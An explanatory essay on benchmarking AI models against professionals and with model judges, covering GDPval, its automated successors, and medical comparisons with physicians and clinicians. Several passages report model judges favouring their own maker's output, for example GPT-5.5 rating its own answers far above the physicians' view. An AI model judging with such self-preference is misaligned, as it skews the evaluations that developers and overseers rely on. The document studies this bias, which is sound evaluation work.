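A physician in Real-POCQi needed about two minutes to compare a pair of answers. In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, a rater needed more than an hour because the answers were finished pieces of work, such as spreadsheets, slide decks and legal memos. One came from a model and the other from a professional in the same occupation. Votes that take this long are hard to collect for every new model, so researchers increasingly use models as judges instead.

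### The tasks and the raters

Patwardhan and colleagues started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within them they chose 44 occupations with the highest total wages and mostly computer-based work, from software developers to audio and video technicians. Professionals then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable the professional produced for it. One request is for a touring band's stage plot, a one-page diagram that shows where every microphone and monitor goes.

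The full set has 1,320 tasks. Raters voted on a subset of 220, five per occupation, which take a professional 404 minutes on average.

The professionals who wrote the tasks had at least four years of experience and 14 on average. They had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz, and fewer than one in ten applicants did. The researchers recruited other professionals from the matching occupation to judge the work. Each rater saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained the ranking in writing.

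Blinding raters is harder when one deliverable is a professional's, because a rater who recognises a chatbot's style knows which one is human work. In a comparison of two models, that rater would learn only that both answers came from machines.

### Nine votes per task

Each model attempted every task three times, and three raters judged each attempt, giving nine votes per task and 1,980 per model. At an hour per vote, rating one model takes about one person's working year, although raters who ranked several deliverables together would have saved some reading.

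The headline figure counts wins and ties together, and in the 2025 results Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6%. (The paper also states that models matched or beat the professionals in "just over half the tasks", which the 47.6% doesn't support.)

Nine votes on one task are far from independent because they all involve the same human deliverable. If the professional did poor work, every model is more likely to win. The table shows how much this could matter for the 47.6% figure.

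| Assumption about the nine votes on a task | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.1 points | 45.4% to 49.8% |
| Correlated at 0.4 | 2.3 points | 43.1% to 52.1% |
| Always identical | 3.4 points | 41.0% to 54.2% |

The middle row is a rough guess based on how often the raters agreed with one another. If that guess is right, the data don't show whether the true figure is above or below 50%.

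Patwardhan and colleagues describe a different bootstrap for their agreement rates. It resamples each deliverable's grades, averages them per deliverable, and then averages over all deliverables. The tasks and deliverables stay the same in every resample, so the interval covers only chance variation in which raters voted. With three grades per deliverable, it is too narrow even for that, because resampling from three values gives on average two-thirds of the true variance.

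### What 50% means against a human

A 50% win rate between two models shows only that raters like them equally. Comparing models with human work measures them against a standard outside the set of models. That standard stays the same when new models are released, so results from different months are comparable, unlike MedArena's ratings, which depend on the pool of opponents.

When ties count as successes, parity is 50% plus half the tie rate, so a model that reaches 50% is still behind. For example, two equally good professionals who tie 10% of the time each win 45%, so each "wins or ties" 55%. With 25% ties, the figure is 62.5%. If 10% of Claude's votes were ties, it won 37.6% and lost 52.4%, a win difference of about −15 points. The public leaderboard reports wins both with and without ties, and Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, shows wins without ties by default.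 A reader who compares a number from one chart with a number from the other could see a large change where there was none.

Each model deliverable is compared with the work of one experienced professional, who had worked on the task before writing it up and knew what a good result looked like. The benchmark contains only one human deliverable per task, so nobody knows how often a second professional would beat the first. If a second professional would win 40% of the time, a model that wins 40% of the time is already as good as a typical colleague.

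The requests partly removed the professionals' advantage of knowing the context by spelling out much of what the task required. Raters judged 89% of the requests well specified. In a side experiment, the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, and GPT-5 did worse. Real requests are often more like the shortened ones.

Model work that lost to a professional's also varied widely in quality. The researchers gave other experts a sample of GPT-5's losing work. These experts rated about 29% of it as bad or catastrophic (3% catastrophic) and about half as usable but weaker than the human version. In the other 23% of cases, they thought the model's work was better.

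Patwardhan and colleagues use the win rate to estimate how much time a professional would save by trying the model first:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × time to do the task oneself

Reviewing the model's work took 109 minutes on average, compared with 404 minutes for a professional to do the whole task, and the model itself needs only a few minutes. Trying the model first therefore saves time only if its win rate is above roughly 27% (109/404). GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have slowed the professional down, while GPT-5, at 39.0%, would have made the work 1.12 times as fast. This calculation assumes that every losing deliverable must be redone from scratch, which understates the model's benefit because many of them were usable. It also leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes that the reviewer misses, which overstates the benefit.

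### Where the benchmark stands now

The results Patwardhan and colleagues published in 2025 are out of date. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had won or tied 70.9% of comparisons on their benchmark, and the best model in the updated results reached roughly 74%. With any plausible share of ties, both models won more often than they lost against human professionals.

The win rate can't go above 100%, although Patwardhan and colleagues present it as a measure with no upper limit. A fixed human opponent therefore becomes less useful as models approach that limit, since two models that beat the professional 95% and 97% of the time are hard to tell apart. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human with stronger models over time, and the automated successors have done this.

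Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a version called GDPval-AA in which models compete on the same 220 tasks. Originally, Gemini 3 Pro alone judged each match as a win, loss or tie, and the company converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* describes a June 2026 revision that replaced the single judge with a rotating panel of three models and set human deliverables at about 1,000 points. A rating above 1,000 meant that, on balance, the judges preferred the model's work to the professionals' work.

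The current version, 2.1, instead sets the scale by fixing DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600 points. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page in late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. The intervals extend about 26 points either side, so the order of these three is uncertain. A model rated ten points higher than another should win 51% of their matches.

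These ratings also depend on how much work a model does on each task. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which corresponds to Astra winning 44% of matches between them. Astra used 24 turns (rounds of action) per task, compared with 45 for Sol.

Artificial Analysis no longer includes GDPval-AA in its main index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives 15% of the index to AA-Briefcase, a newer test built on business projects that last several weeks, where model judges again compare the quality of analysis and presentation. All the votes in both benchmarks come from models, so a rating of 1,866 reflects what professionals would prefer only to the extent that model judges share their preferences.

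### GDPval's automated grader

Patwardhan and colleagues built a judge from GPT-5 and measured how closely it agreed with the experts. They scored a vote as 1 if the rater preferred the model's work, 0 if the rater preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two votes is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a win and a tie have an agreement of 0.5. Agreement averaged 65.7% between the judge and a human rater and 70.8% between two human raters. These figures exclude 12 of the 220 tasks, such as those that require internet access, because the judge could not grade them reliably.

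The five-point gap is more significant than it looks because much of the agreement in both cases is due to chance. If a model gets 40% wins, 10% ties and 50% losses, two votes drawn at random would agree 51% of the time by the same formula. The experts are about 20 points above that and the judge about 15, so the judge reaches about three-quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance.

The calculation also helps explain why agreement was highest for the weakest models. If a model wins 10% of comparisons, ties 5% and loses 85%, chance agreement is 78%. Patwardhan and colleagues decided against kappa because their scores are ordered, but weighted kappa can handle ordered scores. With penalties proportional to the distance between scores, it uses the same agreement formula as theirs and then corrects for chance.

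The judge agreed less with experts when grading work by OpenAI's own stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models favour their own output, and still recommend that human experts do the grading.

### Model judges and physicians

Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro vote on the same pairs of answers as the physicians who saw text only, under the same blinding. The judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best. They disagreed about the other three systems, and GPT-5.5 rated its own answers much more highly than the physicians did, especially on accuracy and clinical utility.

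The researchers summarise this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the systems. It is the number of pairs of systems that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Four systems make six pairs per criterion, or 30 across the five criteria.

| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the physicians' order, out of 30 |
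|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 |
| All three together | −0.067 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 |

The counts in the last column follow from the published averages if no two systems tied in a ranking. A judge that ranked OpenEvidence first on every criterion would get at least 15 pairs right, because OpenEvidence is in half of them. GPT-5.5 got 12, so it must have ranked another system first on some criteria, as must the three judges combined. Even Gemini did no better than a judge that always picked the right winner and ordered the rest at random, which would average 0.5.

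Tau is a harsh measure here because it penalizes a judge as much for reversing two nearly tied systems as for reversing a clear result. The physicians' accuracy results for Claude and Gemini, for example, were within a point of each other. With so few systems, reversing one or two near-ties can change the average a lot.

The judges also produced more extreme win differences than the physicians, which Feng and colleagues call overconfidence. The prompt may partly explain this, because it told the judges to use the full scale and to reserve ties for answers that were "genuinely indistinguishable". Physicians called about 40% of pairs equal on accuracy. The judges' consistency could also widen the margin. If one system is slightly better on most questions, a judge with fixed standards will choose it nearly every time, while a group of physicians with different standards might choose it 55% of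 the time. The judge's margin would then reflect its consistency and be a poor measure of how large the difference would seem to a physician.

Feng and colleagues ran the judges with minimal reasoning and no examples, so better judges are surely possible. Combining several doesn't guarantee an improvement, though, since the three together did worse than Claude or Gemini alone. AA-Briefcase draws one judge from a panel of three for each comparison, so if one judge favours its own maker's models by 15 points, their average advantage is 5 points.

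AA-Briefcase also fits its ratings with a model called Crowd-BT, which extends Bradley–Terry to judges who make mistakes. If p is the chance that submission A is better than B, and η is the chance that the judge reports the better one, then:

P(judge votes for A) = η × p + (1 − η) × (1 − p)

With p = 0.9 and η = 0.8, A gets 74% of the votes. Plain Bradley–Terry would treat 74% as A's true win rate and so underestimate A's lead. The correction assumes that mistakes are equally likely in both directions, so it can't fix self-preference.

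### Testing a judge on unanimous pairs

MOOVE is a website where clinicians write short, deliberately tricky patient cases, compare two models' answers, and rate them on criteria such as safety and clarity. It is run by the group at the Swiss university EPFL that develops the Meditron medical models. *MeditronFO* automates the evaluation with a judge called AutoMOOVE and tests it against the clinicians' votes.

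At least two clinicians had reviewed each of 1,325 pairs of answers, and the researchers kept the 576 pairs on which all the reviewers agreed. On these, the judge (Google's open model Gemma-4-31B) had a kappa of 0.583 with the clinicians, or 0.715 without ties.

Keeping only unanimous pairs makes the test easier. Clinicians tend to be unanimous when one answer contains an obvious mistake, which a judge can also see. If 95% of clinicians would prefer answer A, three of them all agree 86% of the time. If opinion is evenly split, they agree only 25% of the time, so most of the difficult pairs drop out. Disputed pairs are removed because they have no correct verdict to test against, but they make up most of a real comparison between two good models.

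Leaving out ties makes it easier still. The published percentages imply that the judge's 136 disagreements with the clinicians were of three kinds:

| What happened | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The judge picked the other answer | 69 |
| The judge called a tie, the clinicians all picked the same winner | 47 |
| The clinicians all called a tie, the judge picked a winner | 20 |

The figure of 0.715 counts only the 69 against the judge. It leaves out the other 67, including 47 where every clinician saw a difference and the judge recorded a tie. AutoMOOVE records a tie whenever the verdict changes with the order of the answers, so dropping ties removes many of the cases where the judge was unreliable.

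In an appendix, the researchers also compared the judge with the most common verdict among the clinicians on all 1,325 pairs. Kappa fell to 0.361. It was 0.309 between a single clinician and the most common verdict among the others, and 0.223 between two individual clinicians.

Agreement was weakest on safety. Even on the unanimous pairs, the judge's kappa for which answer was safer was 0.311, about the same as the 0.306 between clinicians. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the clinicians' overall verdicts less often than any of the smaller open models did (65.5% against 76.6% for Gemma, with ties included).

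### Agreement between experts as a yardstick

AutoMOOVE agrees with experts as often as experts agree with one another, but there are several reasons to doubt that this makes it as good a judge as an expert.

An automated grader can sometimes agree with experts more often than two experts agree with each other. Suppose that on every question 82% of experts prefer one answer. Two of them agree about 71% of the time, as in GDPval, because either may be in the minority. A judge that always chose the majority's answer would agree with a random expert 82% of the time. If instead the experts were unanimous on some questions and evenly split on the rest, no judge could exceed 71%. The ceiling for GDPval's grader is therefore somewhere between 71% and 82% (ignoring ties), and the grader's 66% may be as much as 16 points short. Noise in each clinician's judgments also explains how AutoMOOVE, which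 is more consistent, can agree with the clinicians' majority better than a clinician does.

A more serious problem is that agreement doesn't show the direction of the errors. Suppose experts prefer X in 50 of 100 comparisons with Y. A judge that gets 25 wrong, about half in each direction, reports a win rate for X close to 50%. A judge that gets 25 wrong, always in X's favour, reports 75%. Both agree with the experts 75% of the time. When individual experts err, their errors partly cancel out over a large panel. A model judge repeats its bias on every question, so adding questions narrows the confidence interval without removing the bias.

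In AutoMOOVE, the result depended on which model was the judge. Three judges with similar kappas on the unanimous pairs (0.583, 0.553 and 0.522) compared a new model built on the small European model EuroLLM-9B with the version before medical training. On the same answers, the new model's win rate was 50.5% with Gemma as judge, 34.2% with Qwen3.8-27B and 70.7% with Muse-Glimmer-30B, and none of the 95% intervals overlap. For the much larger Apertus-70B, all three judges strongly preferred the trained version, with win rates of 84.5% to 90.1%. Model judges can be trusted more when the gap between systems is that large, but that is also when experts are least needed.

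Judges can also agree with physicians because they share a weakness. Feng and colleagues found that the judges matched the physicians best on completeness, where both tended to prefer the longer answer. If the extra length was padding, a judge with the same preference would score well on agreement by repeating the physicians' mistake.

A judge that agrees with experts about some systems may not agree with them about others. On pairs that included Claude 3.7 Sonnet (kappa 0.270 against 0.319) or Llama 3.3 70B, AutoMOOVE agreed with the clinicians' majority less well than a clinician did. Only three of the 1,325 pairs contained an answer by a MeditronFO model, so the clinicians' votes provide little evidence of how well the judge evaluates the models it was meant for. A more direct check would be to have clinicians vote on a sample of those models' answers, including disputed pairs, and compare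 the resulting win rate with the judge's.
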